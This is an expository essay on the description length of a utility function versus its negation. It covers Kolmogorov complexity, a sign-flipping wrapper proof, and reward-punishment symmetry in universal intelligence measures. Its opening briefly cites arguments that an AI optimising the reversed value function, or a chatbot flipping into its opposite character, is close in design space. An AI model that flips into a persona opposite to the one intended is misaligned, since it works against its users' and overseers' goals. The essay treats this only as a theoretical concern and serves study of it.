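# Description Length of a Utility Function and Its Negation

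## Utility functions, their negations and description length

A utility function, U, assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for the outcomes an agent prefers. Its negation, −U, multiplies each number by −1, which reverses the ranking. Two common beliefs about goals seem to conflict on how much information it takes to specify each function.

Some people believe that a good future takes a great deal of information to describe. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Complexity of value* (2016) that an AI able to do the right thing without further human advice would need a large amount of data in its utility function, and that any goal short enough to fit in a few lines would almost certainly be the wrong one. He cites the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures value for their own sake, which includes life, health, pleasure, knowledge,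 beauty, friendship, freedom, novelty and a good reputation. Yudkowsky holds that no single page of Python code could encode this list. He also argues that the description is fragile, so an AI with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte specification might produce none of the value, for instance if the missing part was the requirement that somebody conscious be there to live the good life. He grants that nobody can establish all this for certain without first settling what "value" refers to. Katja Grace states the same argument in two lines at the start of *But exactly how complex and fragile*, a post about her own confusions over it. Bad futures seem to take less information to describe, since a sentence as short as "Fill the universe with paperclips" describes one.

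The other belief is that a goal and its exact opposite lie very close together. Yudkowsky also states this one in *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (2017). He writes that an AI that optimises the true human value function V is close in the space of designs to one that optimises −V, and that any information sufficient to identify V is also sufficient to identify the outcomes where V is lowest. He compares them to a calculator that adds 17 and 17 to get 34 and a closely neighbouring one that gets −34. *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, an essay about chatbots that flip into the reverse of the character their makers wanted, makes the same point in terms of bits. It treats a character as a list of traits, each with a signed number, such as polite +0.8 and deceitful −0.2. Almost all the information goes into specifying the traits, while a sign may need only one bit, so anyone who has already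 located the character needs very few extra bits to reach its opposite.

The two claims seem at first to conflict. If a good goal takes thousands of bits to describe and its exact opposite takes only a few more, then the worst possible goal takes about as many bits as the best one, and being bad doesn't make a goal simpler to describe.

### What a minus sign does to preferences

Decision theorists use two kinds of utility function. An ordinal one records only the order of the options, so any other numbers in the same order serve equally well. Order alone is not enough for choices under uncertainty, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* shows. One even gamble is between options with ordinal utilities 2 and 4, and another is between options with utilities 0 and 5. The first gamble has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps the options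 in the same order, but the second gamble then has the higher average, 5 against 3.

A cardinal utility function also records how far apart the options are, and lotteries let us measure these distances. In the encyclopedia's example, a traveller prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam and Cardiff to Bangkok. Suppose the traveller is indifferent between a guaranteed trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam scores 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must score 3/4. If Amsterdam scores 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok must score 4. The second scale is four times the first plus one, and both represent the same preferences.

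This freedom is general. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that an agent whose preferences over lotteries satisfy a few axioms acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes that function as unique up to positive affine transformation, and compares the leftover freedom to the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. The reason takes one line of algebra. The expected utility of a lottery L is the sum of each outcome's probability times its utility. Replace U with aU + b, and because the probabilities add up to 1,

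expected value of (aU + b) = a × (expected value of U) + b.

When a is above 0, the lottery with the higher expected value under U also has the higher expected value under aU + b, so the two functions express the same preferences.

When a is negative, aU + b reverses every preference of U. For example, −3U + 7 equals 3 × (−U) + 7, a positive affine transformation of −U, so it represents the same preferences as −U. When a is 0, all outcomes tie. If a is not 0 and U does not rate all outcomes equally, the functions aU + b represent only two sets of preferences, those of U and those of −U, so the direction of a utility function is a single binary choice.

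Nearly everything else about the preferences is the same under U and −U, including the rates at which one outcome trades off against another. A traveller with the negated utilities scores Amsterdam 0, Bangkok −3/4 and Cardiff −1, and so ranks Cardiff last. The traveller is still indifferent between Bangkok and the same 3/4 lottery, because that lottery is now also worth −3/4.

A utility function and its negation can have similar description lengths even though they represent opposite goals. Research on reinforcement learning, where an agent collects a numerical reward as it acts, has found that they can also be close in numerical distance. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) rejects the ordinary distance between lists of rewards as a measure of how much two reward functions differ. A reward function R and a large positive multiple of it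 can be very far apart numerically, yet they put all policies (rules for choosing actions) in the same order. For a tiny number ε, εR and −εR can be arbitrarily close, yet they order the policies in opposite ways unless R is trivial. *STARC* (2023) adds that a policy optimal under R is maximally bad under −R, and that this remains true however much both functions are scaled down.

### Kolmogorov complexity and the simplicity prior

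To compare description lengths one has to fix what counts as a description. The usual choice is a program, meaning a finite string of bits that a computer can run. The computer in question is the reference machine, and it must be universal, that is, able to simulate any other computer when someone supplies the right instructions. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, use this apparatus to define machine intelligence, and their definition of the Kolmogorov complexity K of a string x is the standard one:

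K(x) = the smallest length, in bits, of a program p such that the reference machine running p outputs x.

A string of a trillion zeros has low K, despite its length, because a short program can print it by looping a trillion times. A long string of coin flips almost certainly has no such shortcut. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in 1,024 can be compressed by more than ten bits.

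The idea carries over from strings to utility functions. Legg and Hutter apply it to environments by numbering all the computable ones and taking the complexity of an environment's number. For a utility function, one can take K(U) to be the length of the shortest program that, given a description of any outcome, prints that outcome's score. This assumes that U is computable. K itself is not computable, so although any working program for U gives an upper bound on K(U), no general procedure finds the true minimum. But comparing K(U) with K(−U) does not require knowing either value.

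That comparison uses conditional complexity, K(x given y), which is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when it receives y as input. Let y be a million coin flips and x the same flips in reverse order. Each string alone has a complexity of about a million bits, but K(x given y) is tiny because a short program can reverse any string. *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* makes an informal claim of this kind when it says that the antipode takes only a "few extra bits" to specify given the original. For utility functions, the matching quantity is K(−U given U), which stays below a constant because a short, fixed addition to any program for U can flip the sign of its output.

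Description length also matters for probability. Given the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, most people expect 10. Legg and Hutter point out that the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers but continues with 58. People reject it because they apply Occam's razor, the rule that one should prefer the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence. The simplicity prior quantifies this rule by giving an object of complexity K a weight of about 2 to the power −K. Each additional bit halves the weight, just as it halves the chance of producing a given program by coin flips. Legg and Hutter's definition also requires that no program for the machine be the beginning of another, so that the weights add up to no more than 1.

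The prior uses only the shortest program for each object, but by the coding theorem, counting all the programs that produce the object changes its weight by at most a constant factor. *Limit on the computational power of C-random strings* (Milovanov, 2026) lists this theorem among the standard results. The theorem also makes it easy to convert between lengths and odds. A difference of one bit in K means odds of two to one, and an object whose K is 20 bits higher gets about a millionth of the weight.

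### How much the choice of machine matters

All of these quantities depend on the reference machine. For example, sorted lists have shorter descriptions in a programming language with a built-in sorting command than in one without. However, by the invariance theorem, due to Andrey Kolmogorov and Ray Solomonoff, switching from one universal machine to another changes K by at most a constant that depends on the two machines but not on the object described.

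Because the new machine is universal, some program q makes it simulate the old one. If q is placed in front of any program for the old machine, the new machine produces the same output. So the new complexity of every string is at most the old complexity plus the length of q. A program that makes the old machine simulate the new one gives the matching bound in the other direction.

A toy machine B, adapted from a construction of Milovanov's, illustrates this. B is based on an ordinary universal machine A. If B's input begins with five zeros, B discards them and runs the rest as A would. A 300-bit program for A therefore becomes a 305-bit program for B, and any string's complexity is at most five bits higher on B than on A.

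The designer of B can freely choose what B does with the remaining inputs, which begin with a 1. Suppose the input "1" makes B print one particular string of a million coin flips. That string has a complexity of one bit on B and about a million bits on A. The invariance theorem still holds, but a program that imitates B on A must contain the string, so the constant in that direction is about a million bits.

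Legg and Hutter expect the constant to be small for reasonable universal machines. That is plausible for the languages programmers use, but the theorem does not include the assumption that the machine is reasonable. The constant can also matter. Earlier work had found a universal machine for which a fast algorithm can decide which programs eventually stop if it can freely consult a list of all incompressible strings. Milovanov uses the freedom in his construction to build a universal machine for which no fast algorithm can do this with such a list.

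### Ten requirements

Suppose, for example, that a good outcome has to satisfy ten requirements, each of which either holds or fails. Ten bits then describe an outcome, with a 1 for each requirement that holds, and there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible outcomes. Let U be the number of requirements met. Then 1111111111 scores 10, 0000000000 scores 0, and every other outcome scores somewhere in between.

In the programming language Python, U and −U are a line each:

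```
U     = lambda x: x.count("1")
neg_U = lambda x: -x.count("1")
```

Apart from the names, the second line is one character longer, or eight bits in an ordinary text encoding. This difference depends on how one writes the function. The expression `x.count("0")` counts the failed requirements. Its value is 10 − U, a positive affine transformation of −U, so it represents the same preferences as −U, and it is as long as the expression for U.

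The programs for U and −U are both very short for functions of this kind because the scores follow a rule. An arbitrary assignment of whole-number scores from 0 to 10 to the 1,024 outcomes would typically take about 3,500 bits to write down, or about 3.5 bits per score.

The example deliberately takes the ten bits as given. In Yudkowsky's setting, most of the difficulty lies in finding code that can decide whether a requirement holds, such as whether a friendship is real or hallucinated. If each of the ten tests took 1,000 bits, U would need about 10,000 bits instead of one line. A program for −U could run the same ten tests and count the results with the opposite sign.

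Three other things may explain the impression that bad goals have shorter descriptions. The target set, meaning the outcomes that score at or above a chosen threshold, may be much smaller for good goals than for bad ones. People may be thinking of the complement of the target set, which is every outcome below the threshold, whereas −U is highest at the antipode, the outcome where all ten requirements fail. Or the impression may rest on human assumptions about which goals count as good.

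## Why negating a utility function adds only a constant number of bits

The proof uses one short program, a wrapper, that works for every utility function. Let M be the reference machine and let p be a shortest program for U, so that M running p on any outcome x prints the score U(x). The wrapper w is a fixed string of bits. When w is placed before p, M runs p on x and prints the result with its sign reversed.

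Because M is universal, some string w makes it flip the sign of the answer it would give to whatever follows w. A machine M is universal in Ray Solomonoff's sense if, for every other machine V, some string v makes M behave like V on whatever follows v. Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025), in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, trace this definition to Solomonoff's work of 1964. Solomonoff called v the "translation instructions" from one machine to the other. Here V is a machine that does what M does and then flips the sign of the answer, and w is the string of translation instructions for V.

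The program wp computes −U, and its length is the length of p plus the length of w. Call the length of w c. The shortest program for −U cannot be longer than wp, so

K(−U) ≤ K(U) + c.

The constant c does not depend on U, because the same w works in front of any program. The inequality therefore also holds with −U in place of U. Since the negation of −U is U,

K(U) ≤ K(−U) + c.

Together the two lines mean that K(U) and K(−U) differ by at most c bits, whichever is larger.

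A constant bound on its own is a weak result, because every fixed, computable change to a utility function has one. For example, if F is a function with a complexity of a million bits, a single wrapper can change any U to U + F. The added length is therefore bounded by a constant, but that constant is about a million bits because the wrapper has to contain F. Negation differs only in that its wrapper is very short in ordinary programming languages.

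Some textbooks require only that the machine used to define K be optimal, meaning that its descriptions are at most a constant longer than those of any other machine. Bauwens and colleagues point out that an optimal machine might accept only programs of even length. A wrapper with an odd number of bits would then make every valid program invalid. The bound still holds, because p describes −U on the sign-flipping machine V. Since M is optimal, it has a description of −U at most a constant longer than p. The proof does not cover languages in which one program cannot run another.

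The same authors note that on some universal machines every complexity is an even number, so K(U) and K(−U) are either equal or at least two bits apart. The bound holds on every universal machine, though c depends on the machine. A sharper claim, such as "U is one bit simpler than −U", can be true on one machine and false on another.

### Describing one function given the other

U and −U are much more closely related than their similar complexity alone implies, because K(−U given U) is also below a constant. Two separate sequences of a million coin flips have similar complexity too, about a million bits each, but a copy of the first doesn't help describe the second.

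If the input is a program for U, a short, fixed program can print w followed by a copy of the input, and the combined string is a program for −U. If the input is instead a black box that returns U's score for any outcome, a short, fixed program can pass each outcome to the box and flip the sign of the result. Neither program depends on U. The bound also holds, with a different constant, when the reference machine changes, because the invariance theorem covers conditional complexity, as *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* (2026) explains.

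Describing both functions therefore takes barely more bits than describing one. If K(U) is a million bits, describing the pair takes slightly more than a million bits, while describing two unrelated functions of that size would take about two million. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann use this fact in a theorem about inferring people's preferences from their behaviour.

One could also derive the bound on K(−U) from the conditional bound, using a general theorem about the complexity of pairs, but this would give a larger constant than writing the wrapper directly. General theorems tend to have large constants. John Tromp designed an unusually concise reference machine, based on combinatory logic, and worked out some of these constants. According to Bauwens and colleagues, the constant for pairs is 1,876 bits on Tromp's machine.

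Limits on running time change this result little. Some versions of K count only programs that finish within t steps, since a short program that outlasts the universe has no practical use. If p finishes within t steps and the machine can call p directly, wp needs those t steps and a few more to change the sign. So the complexity of −U with a slightly higher limit is at most the complexity of U with the limit t, plus c. A machine that has to simulate p step by step loses more time, but the slowdown does not depend on which outcomes p scores highly. Another measure, due to Leonid Levin, adds the base-2 logarithm of the running time to the program's length. If p takes a million steps and changing the sign takes ten, the logarithm rises by about 0.000014 bits. Under a strict limit, the extra steps matter only if p barely finishes in time, because wp may then exceed the limit.

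### How much a constant matters

Twenty bits are 0.002% of a million-bit description, so for someone who wants to know how long a utility function is, the bound is as good as equality. Probabilities are much more sensitive. Under the simplicity prior U has a weight of about 2 to the power −K(U), and −U has a weight of about 2 to the power −K(−U), so the odds between them are

2 to the power (K(−U) − K(U)).

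The bound places these odds somewhere between 2 to the power −c and 2 to the power c. If we know that a goal is either U or −U, the less favoured of the two could be as improbable as this:

| c, in bits | Highest possible odds | Lowest possible probability of the less favoured function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 33% |
| 10 | 1,024 to 1 | about 0.1% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 to 1 | about 0.0001% |

These odds do not shrink as U gets longer. A twenty-bit gap means odds of about a million to one whether U takes a thousand bits or a billion. The same limits hold when we count all the programs for each function instead of only the shortest. Every program p for U has a partner wp for −U with 2^−c times its weight, so the total weight of −U is at least 2^−c times the total weight of U.

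The constant c is an upper limit, and the true gap may be zero. In the Python example with ten requirements, the minus sign took eight bits, which would permit odds of up to 256 to 1. But counting the failed requirements instead of the fulfilled ones reversed the preferences without adding any bits.

Andrey Kolmogorov expected reasonable reference machines to give complexities that differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, a difference small enough that one could still speak of the complexity of the text of *War and Peace*. Levin replied in 1977 that complexity often appears in an exponent, where an acceptable constant is only tens of bits. Bauwens and colleagues, who quote both, suggest that the constants between two practical languages are roughly 10,000 to 100,000 bits, because an interpreter for a language like Pascal took several kilobytes on old 8-bit computers.

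These figures are for switching between machines, whereas c is the cost of a sign flip on one machine. They matter here because a small c on one machine guarantees little about c on another. Suppose that moving from machine A to machine B adds at most a bits to any complexity, and that moving back adds at most b bits. To bound the cost of negation on B, one can go from B to A, flip the sign there and return:

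c on B ≤ (c on A) + a + b.

If a and b are a few hundred bits each, this inequality permits astronomical odds between U and −U on B, even if negation adds only one bit on A. A useful limit requires writing the wrapper for B itself and counting its bits.

### Machines with a large constant

A universal machine can have a one-bit program for an arbitrary string of a million coin flips, as in the earlier example of the toy machine with the input "1". Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, uses a similar machine, on which the string has a probability of more than one half, compared with about 2 to the power −1,000,000 on an ordinary machine.

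The same trick works on utility functions. If U has a complexity of about a million bits on an ordinary machine, we can build a new machine that computes U when the program is "0" and, when the program starts with 1, runs the rest as the ordinary machine would. On the new machine, K(U) is one bit. Every program for −U must start with 1, so K(−U) is still about a million bits. The proof still holds, but with a c of about a million bits. A wrapper that negates the output of every program on this machine must also negate the output of "0", so it must contain a description of U.

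That machine is biased toward a single function, but a designer can also build one that is biased toward one direction across all utility functions. Machine D, for example, compares a function's scores for 1111111111, the outcome where all ten requirements hold, and 0000000000, where all ten fail. If a program starts with 0, D runs the rest as an ordinary machine would, but only if the resulting function scores 1111111111 higher. If it starts with twenty 1s, D runs the rest without this check, so D can still compute anything and is universal. A function that scores 1111111111 higher needs one extra bit on D, and its negation needs twenty. If the two were equally complex on the ordinary machine, D makes the first about 524,000 times as probable as the second.

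A few bits can also determine what an agent does. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, study AIXI, a theoretical agent that weights every computable environment by its simplicity and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. For any computable policy, they build a prior that strongly favours an environment where departing from that policy leads to zero reward forever. AIXI then follows the policy as long as it expects more than a small reward ε from doing so. The universal machine that defines this prior can simulate the original one with only about −log₂ ε extra bits, or ten bits when ε is 0.001. In pure prediction, such a change adds at most a constant number of errors, but AIXI has no comparable guarantee because it may never try the actions that would correct its prior.

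### Rewards and punishments in a measure of intelligence

AIXI belongs to the same theory as the measure of machine intelligence that Legg and Hutter proposed. The measure contains a simplicity prior over goals, so it is a good place to see what an unequal treatment of U and −U would do. An agent π interacts with an environment μ, which sends it observations and rewards in response to its actions. If V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect from μ, the agent's intelligence is

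Υ(π) = the sum over all environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

Simpler environments get more weight, and each environment includes a goal because it defines which outcomes are rewarded. In the original definition, every reward lies between 0 and 1, and the total reward in any environment is at most 1. An agent that acts at random scores low but above zero, because some environments give rewards no matter what the agent does.

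Leike and Hutter observe that scoring very low on this measure is exactly as hard as scoring very high. Replacing every reward r with 1 − r turns an agent that minimises reward into one that maximises it, so the lowest score belongs to a version of AIXI that minimises reward.

*Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (Alexander and Hutter, 2021) extends the measure to punishments by allowing rewards between −1 and 1. With this change, the total reward may not exist. For example, if an environment alternates between +1 and −1 forever, the running total never settles. The extended measure therefore includes only computable environments in which every agent's expected total reward exists and lies between −1 and 1.

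They then define a dual for each environment and each agent. The dual environment μ′ is the same as μ except that the sign of every reward is reversed. If μ gives a reward of ½ for pressing the left button and −½ for pressing the right, μ′ gives −½ for left and ½ for right. The dual agent π′ acts as π would if the sign of every reward it received were reversed. Taking the dual twice gives back the original environment or agent.

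When the dual agent π′ interacts with μ′, it perceives each reward of −½ as the ½ that π would have received from μ. It therefore takes the same actions with the same probabilities as π does in μ, but every reward has the opposite sign, so V(π′, μ′) = −V(π, μ). Replacing μ with μ′ gives V(π′, μ) = −V(π, μ′), which the later proof uses.

### Making the symmetry exact

On an arbitrary machine, K(μ) and K(μ′) may differ by a few bits. Alexander and Hutter remove the difference by modifying the machine. They take any prefix-free universal machine and require every program to begin with a one-bit keyword, POS or NEG. After POS, the new machine runs the rest of the program as the old one would. After NEG, it reverses the rewards in the interaction history, runs the rest of the program on the altered history, and reverses the rewards in the output. If POS followed by y is a program for μ, then NEG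 followed by y is a program for μ′ of the same length, and vice versa. So K(μ) and K(μ′) are equal on the new machine, and both are one bit more than the smaller of the two complexities on the old machine.

To apply the NEG keyword, the machine must find the coded history in its input and reverse the rewards in it. In this formalism the input is a single string, made up of a program followed by a coded history, with no marker between them. If one history had the code 01 and another had the code 1, a string ending in 01 could be a program followed by the first history, or a program one bit longer followed by the second. Alexander and Hutter therefore require a suffix-free encoding, in which no code forms the end of another, so that only one split is possible. One such encoding starts every code with an opening bracket, ends it with a closing bracket and uses neither in between.

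The theorem is about environments, but the construction is simpler for utility functions. An environment can react to the rewards it has already given, so NEG must alter the history as well as the output. A utility function only outputs a score, so a machine with the two keywords can run the program and flip the sign of the result, without finding where the program ends. On that machine, K(U) = K(−U) for every U, so the bound holds with c = 0.

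Bauwens and colleagues describe a slightly different modification that lets any chosen operation be applied by adding one bit. If the input begins with 1, the new machine runs the rest as the old machine would. If it begins with 0, the new machine runs the rest by these same rules and applies the operation to the output. When the operation is a sign flip, negation adds at most one bit. But a function that was simpler than its negation on the old machine, by any margin, is simpler by exactly one bit on the new one, because its program needs a 1 in front while the program for its negation needs 01. This machine therefore limits the odds to two to one but preserves the old machine's preference, which the POS and NEG keywords remove.

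With exact symmetry, the intelligence of the dual agent is the negative of the original agent's. The proof takes three steps:

Υ(π′) = the sum of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π′, μ)
= −(the sum of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ′))
= −(the sum of 2^(−K(μ′)) × V(π, μ′)) = −Υ(π).

The second line uses the rule for duals, and the third replaces K(μ) with K(μ′), which equals it. The last sum is Υ(π) with its terms reordered, because taking the dual of every permitted environment gives the same set of environments.

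An agent that ignores rewards is its own dual, so Υ(π) = −Υ(π) and its intelligence is zero. For example, an agent that always presses the left button gains ½ in μ and loses ½ in μ′, and these cancel because the two environments have equal weight. If μ′ were one bit more complex than μ, μ′ would have half the weight of μ, and half of the undeserved gain would remain. Alexander and Hutter note that every agent has positive intelligence if the machine gives enough weight to an environment where every agent receives a total reward of +1.

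The sign of an agent's score takes one bit to write down, but it may be impossible to compute. Someone who knew that the score was negative could make the agent useful by reversing its rewards. Alexander and Hutter describe a symmetric machine on which no algorithm can always tell whether an agent's score is above or below zero. The measure on this machine depends almost entirely on one environment and its dual. The environment first gives a reward of 0.01 and then waits for the code of a program. If it receives one, it gives a reward of −0.51, runs the program, and gives a reward of 1 if the program ever stops. Suppose an agent submits a certain program after a positive first reward and does nothing after a negative one. Its total in this environment is 0.5 if the program stops and −0.5 if it never does, while the dual contributes only −0.01. Computing the sign of the agent's score would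 therefore determine whether the program stops, which no algorithm can do for all programs.

### Negating rewards and shifting them down

Alexander and Hutter compare two ways of turning rewards between 0 and 1 into punishments between −1 and 0. One negates each reward, replacing r by −r, and the other shifts it down, replacing r by r − 1. An agent that knows its environment perfectly generally behaves differently after a negation, but it behaves the same after a shift because the best available option is still the best. Likewise, adding a constant to a utility function preserves the preferences it represents, while multiplying it by −1 reverses them.

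The match fails if the agent can end the interaction. A gambler should never leave a slot machine that always pays between 0 and 1 dollars, but should leave at once if it always pays between −1 and 0. The shift subtracts a dollar per round, so the total subtracted grows with the length of the game instead of being the same for every outcome. AIXI also changes its behaviour after a shift, and researchers have interpreted this in terms of the agent's death.

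Negation and shifting also affect the total reward differently. If an environment gives a reward of 0 at every step, the total is 0, and negation leaves it at 0. A shift that lowers each reward to −1 makes the total fall without limit. The symmetry theorem requires an operation that turns every permitted environment into another permitted one, which negation does and a shift does not.

### The sign bit in a working test

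In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) put a sign bit into a practical test ten years before the symmetry theorems. They estimate an agent's intelligence by running it in randomly generated environments. Their reference machine is a version of BF, an eight-symbol programming language, with an added instruction for writing a random symbol. They draw the programs at random, so shorter programs are more likely to be selected and the average reward needs no further weighting. Rewards range from −100 to +100.

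The first bit of each program determines whether the test negates the rewards. When that bit is random, an agent that acts at random has an expected score of zero. Legg and Veness credit this baseline to José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe, and Alexander and Hutter credit Legg and Veness for the initial bit.

The bit also makes the estimates more precise. Legg and Veness run every program twice, once with the bit off and once with it on, and average the two results. If each result has variance v and their correlation is −0.5, the average has variance v/4, compared with v/2 for two independent runs. The size of the improvement depended on the agent.

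### Whether a symmetric machine is the natural choice

Alexander and Hutter's construction works on any prefix-free universal machine, however asymmetric. The version for utility functions would turn even machine D into a symmetric one. So the existence of symmetric machines is not evidence against D's bias toward one direction, and preferring symmetric machines requires a separate argument.

Alexander and Hutter give two arguments for treating rewards and punishments symmetrically, so that an agent π and its dual π′ get opposite scores. First, they regard it as only a convention that positive numbers are rewards and negative ones punishments. A parallel universe could adopt the opposite convention and have an equally valid theory of reinforcement learning, so an unbiased program should state which convention it uses. Second, they imagine an agent that flips a coin before each interaction,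 then acts as π on heads and as π′ on tails. Swapping heads and tails turns this agent into its dual but seems to make no real difference, so the agent and its dual should have the same score. They also find it reasonable that an agent with a nonzero score should score differently from its dual. If so, the coin-flipping agent must score zero. Its score should be the average of the scores of π and π′, so those scores must be opposite. Alexander and Hutter call this property natural and reasonable but say explicitly that it is not an absolute law.

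One difficulty is that the same method produces many other symmetries. Alexander and Hutter leave it as an exercise to build a machine on which relabelling an agent's possible actions never changes an environment's complexity. Müller shows that such symmetries cannot all hold at once. He looked for a natural probability distribution over machines by letting them simulate one another at random, on the idea that unnatural machines are hard to simulate. This works for some sets of machines. If such a set includes, for every machine, another that prints the same output with all its bits inverted, then 10111 and 01000 get the same probability. But a set that is symmetric under every computable renaming of the outputs would have to give infinitely many strings the same probability. That probability could only be zero, since the total cannot exceed 1, so the set of all universal machines has no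 such distribution. Symmetry under negation alone avoids this problem because it only groups functions in pairs, but someone still has to choose it over other symmetries.

Other attempts to single out a natural machine have not settled the matter either. One could require that the chosen machine and some standard machine simulate each other with short programs, but Leike and Hutter object that this only moves the choice to the standard machine. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) treats the choice of machine as equivalent to the choice of an encoding scheme, because universal machines that share a scheme give the same output for every input. This helps because it is easier to argue for a natural encoding than for a natural machine. Writing numbers with a separate sign bit treats plus and minus alike, which is a fair reason to expect a small c, but machine D could use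 the same notation and still require nineteen more bits for one direction.

The strongest reason for symmetry in these papers is that a test of intelligence should not reward an agent that ignores its rewards. Giving each environment and its dual equal weight prevents this. A prior over the goals that people or machines actually have serves a different purpose. Legg and Veness suggest that a more complex reference machine should resemble the real world, so that each problem is about as probable in the test as in reality. On such a machine, U and −U would have equal weight only if the world produced both about equally often.

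## Description languages in which negation is expensive

The constant bound on negation requires a language in which one program can run another and change its output. Search patterns, simple automata and logical formulas with a fixed layout do not allow this, and in some of these formats a short description can have an enormously long negation. Most of the results about them concern yes-or-no properties rather than graded scores. A yes-or-no property corresponds to a utility function U that gives 1 to outcomes with the property and 0 to all others. Negating the property means taking its complement, 1 − U, which represents the same preferences as −U.

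### Logical formulas

Take ten pairs of statements, x₁ and y₁ up to x₁₀ and y₁₀, each of which may be true or false. The property "some pair has both statements true" takes ten terms when we write it as an OR of ANDs:

(x₁ AND y₁) OR (x₂ AND y₂) OR … OR (x₁₀ AND y₁₀).

A property that holds when both statements are true in at least one of ten pairs can be written as an OR of ten ANDs, one for each pair. Its negation holds when every pair contains at least one false statement. Written as an OR of ANDs, the negation needs a separate term for each way to choose one false statement from every pair, which makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 terms. For n pairs, the property takes n terms and its negation takes 2ⁿ.

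No equivalent formula in this layout has fewer terms. Consider the 1,024 cases in which exactly one statement in each pair is false. The negation is true in all of them, so each case must make some term true. Suppose a single term were true in two of these cases. In at least one pair, only x is false in one case and only y is false in the other. The term cannot mention either statement of that pair, because each is true in one case and false in the other. The term would therefore stay true if both statements were true, but the negation is false whenever both statements in a pair are true. So each case needs its own term. *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2002) uses a formula of the same kind in a comparison of about a dozen formats.

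The lengths are reversed in the other common layout, an AND of ORs, where the negation takes ten clauses, such as (NOT x₁ OR NOT y₁), and the original property takes 1,024. Negating an OR of ANDs turns every AND into an OR, every OR into an AND and every statement into its opposite, which always gives an AND of ORs of the same size. Negation would therefore add little length in a language that accepted both layouts.

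Many properties have no such gap. In the example with ten requirements, "at least nine hold" takes ten terms of nine requirements each, and its negation, "at least two fail", takes 45 terms of two requirements each. Requirements appear 90 times in each formula, and the two counts are also equal at every other threshold.

Negation also adds no length to a decision diagram, a flowchart that asks about one statement at a time and ends at a box marked true or false. Swapping the marks on the end boxes negates it. Darwiche and Marquis list decision diagrams and unrestricted formulas among the formats that are easy to negate. Formats that can be hard to negate include ORs of ANDs, ANDs of ORs and plain lists of all the true cases. People still use these restricted formats because they make other tasks quick. For instance, checking whether an OR of ANDs can ever be true only requires finding a term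 that does not contradict itself. For unrestricted formulas, no known method for this check has a running time that stays below a fixed power of the formula's length.

A structured d-DNNF is a circuit of AND and OR gates, restricted so that it is easy to count the cases in which it is true. The inputs of an AND gate share no variables, so their counts multiply, and the inputs of an OR gate are never true together, so their counts add. The AND gates must also split the variables according to one fixed tree. Vinall-Smeeth (2024), in *Structured d-DNNF Is Not Closed Under Negation*, proved that some functions have a circuit of size n but their negations need circuits of size roughly n to the power log n, which grows faster than any fixed power of n. How much negation could enlarge these circuits had been an open question for sixteen years. *Proof Systems Based on Structured Circuits* (2026)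 notes that structured d-DNNF circuits can still be much smaller than those of a stricter format in which negation does not cause this growth.

### Regular expressions

A regular expression is a search pattern that combines symbols in three ways: by writing patterns one after another, by offering a choice between patterns (+), and by repeating a pattern any number of times (*). The following expression matches every string of 0s and 1s in which some two symbols ten places apart differ:

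```
(0+1)* ( 0 (0+1)⁹ 1  +  1 (0+1)⁹ 0 ) (0+1)*
```

The expression for strings in which some two symbols ten places apart differ has 89 symbols and operators when written out without superscripts. The complement contains the strings in which all symbols ten places apart agree, and every expression for it has a length of at least 1,023. The first expression only has to describe one place where the symbols differ, but an expression for the complement has to cover all 1,024 possible blocks of ten symbols.

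Gelade and Neven (2008), in *Succinctness of the Complement and Intersection of Regular Expressions*, proved that complementing a regular expression can increase its length doubly exponentially. For every n, they give an expression of length proportional to n whose complement requires an expression of length at least 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which is more than four billion when n is 5. Cseresnyes and Seiwert (2020), in *Regular expression length via arithmetic formula complexity*, also credit Gruber and Holzer with a doubly exponential bound.

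The strings in Gelade and Neven's complement encode walks through a network of 2ⁿ numbered points. Each step records its start and end as n-bit numbers and must start where the previous step ended. The short expression lists the ways a string can fail to be a walk, such as a symbol in the wrong place or a bit that differs between the end of one step and the start of the next. An expression for the walks has to cover every route through the network. Ehrenfeucht and Zeiger showed in 1976 that the length of such an expression grows exponentially with the number of points, so here it grows doubly exponentially with n.

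Some restricted expressions avoid this worst case. XML Schema, a standard for describing the structure of documents, allows only "one-unambiguous" expressions. Someone matching a string against such an expression from left to right can always tell which symbol of the expression matches the current character without looking ahead. The expression aa* qualifies, but a*a does not, because any a in the string might be the last one, which must match the final a of the expression. Gelade and Neven show how to construct the complement of a one-unambiguous expression in cubic time, so the increase in length is at most polynomial. The new expression may not be one-unambiguous.

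Adding a NOT operator to the language reduces the gap to one symbol, since the complement of any expression r is then ¬r. The double exponential increase therefore occurs because ordinary regular expressions lack this operator.

### Automata

A deterministic finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time, moves between a fixed number of states, and accepts the string if it finishes in an accepting state. Swapping the accepting and rejecting states negates the automaton without adding states, but both automata can be large. An automaton for Gelade and Neven's walks must track which of the 2ⁿ points the walk has reached, so it needs at least 2ⁿ states. The automaton for strings that are not walks is just as large, although a regular expression of length proportional to n describes those strings.

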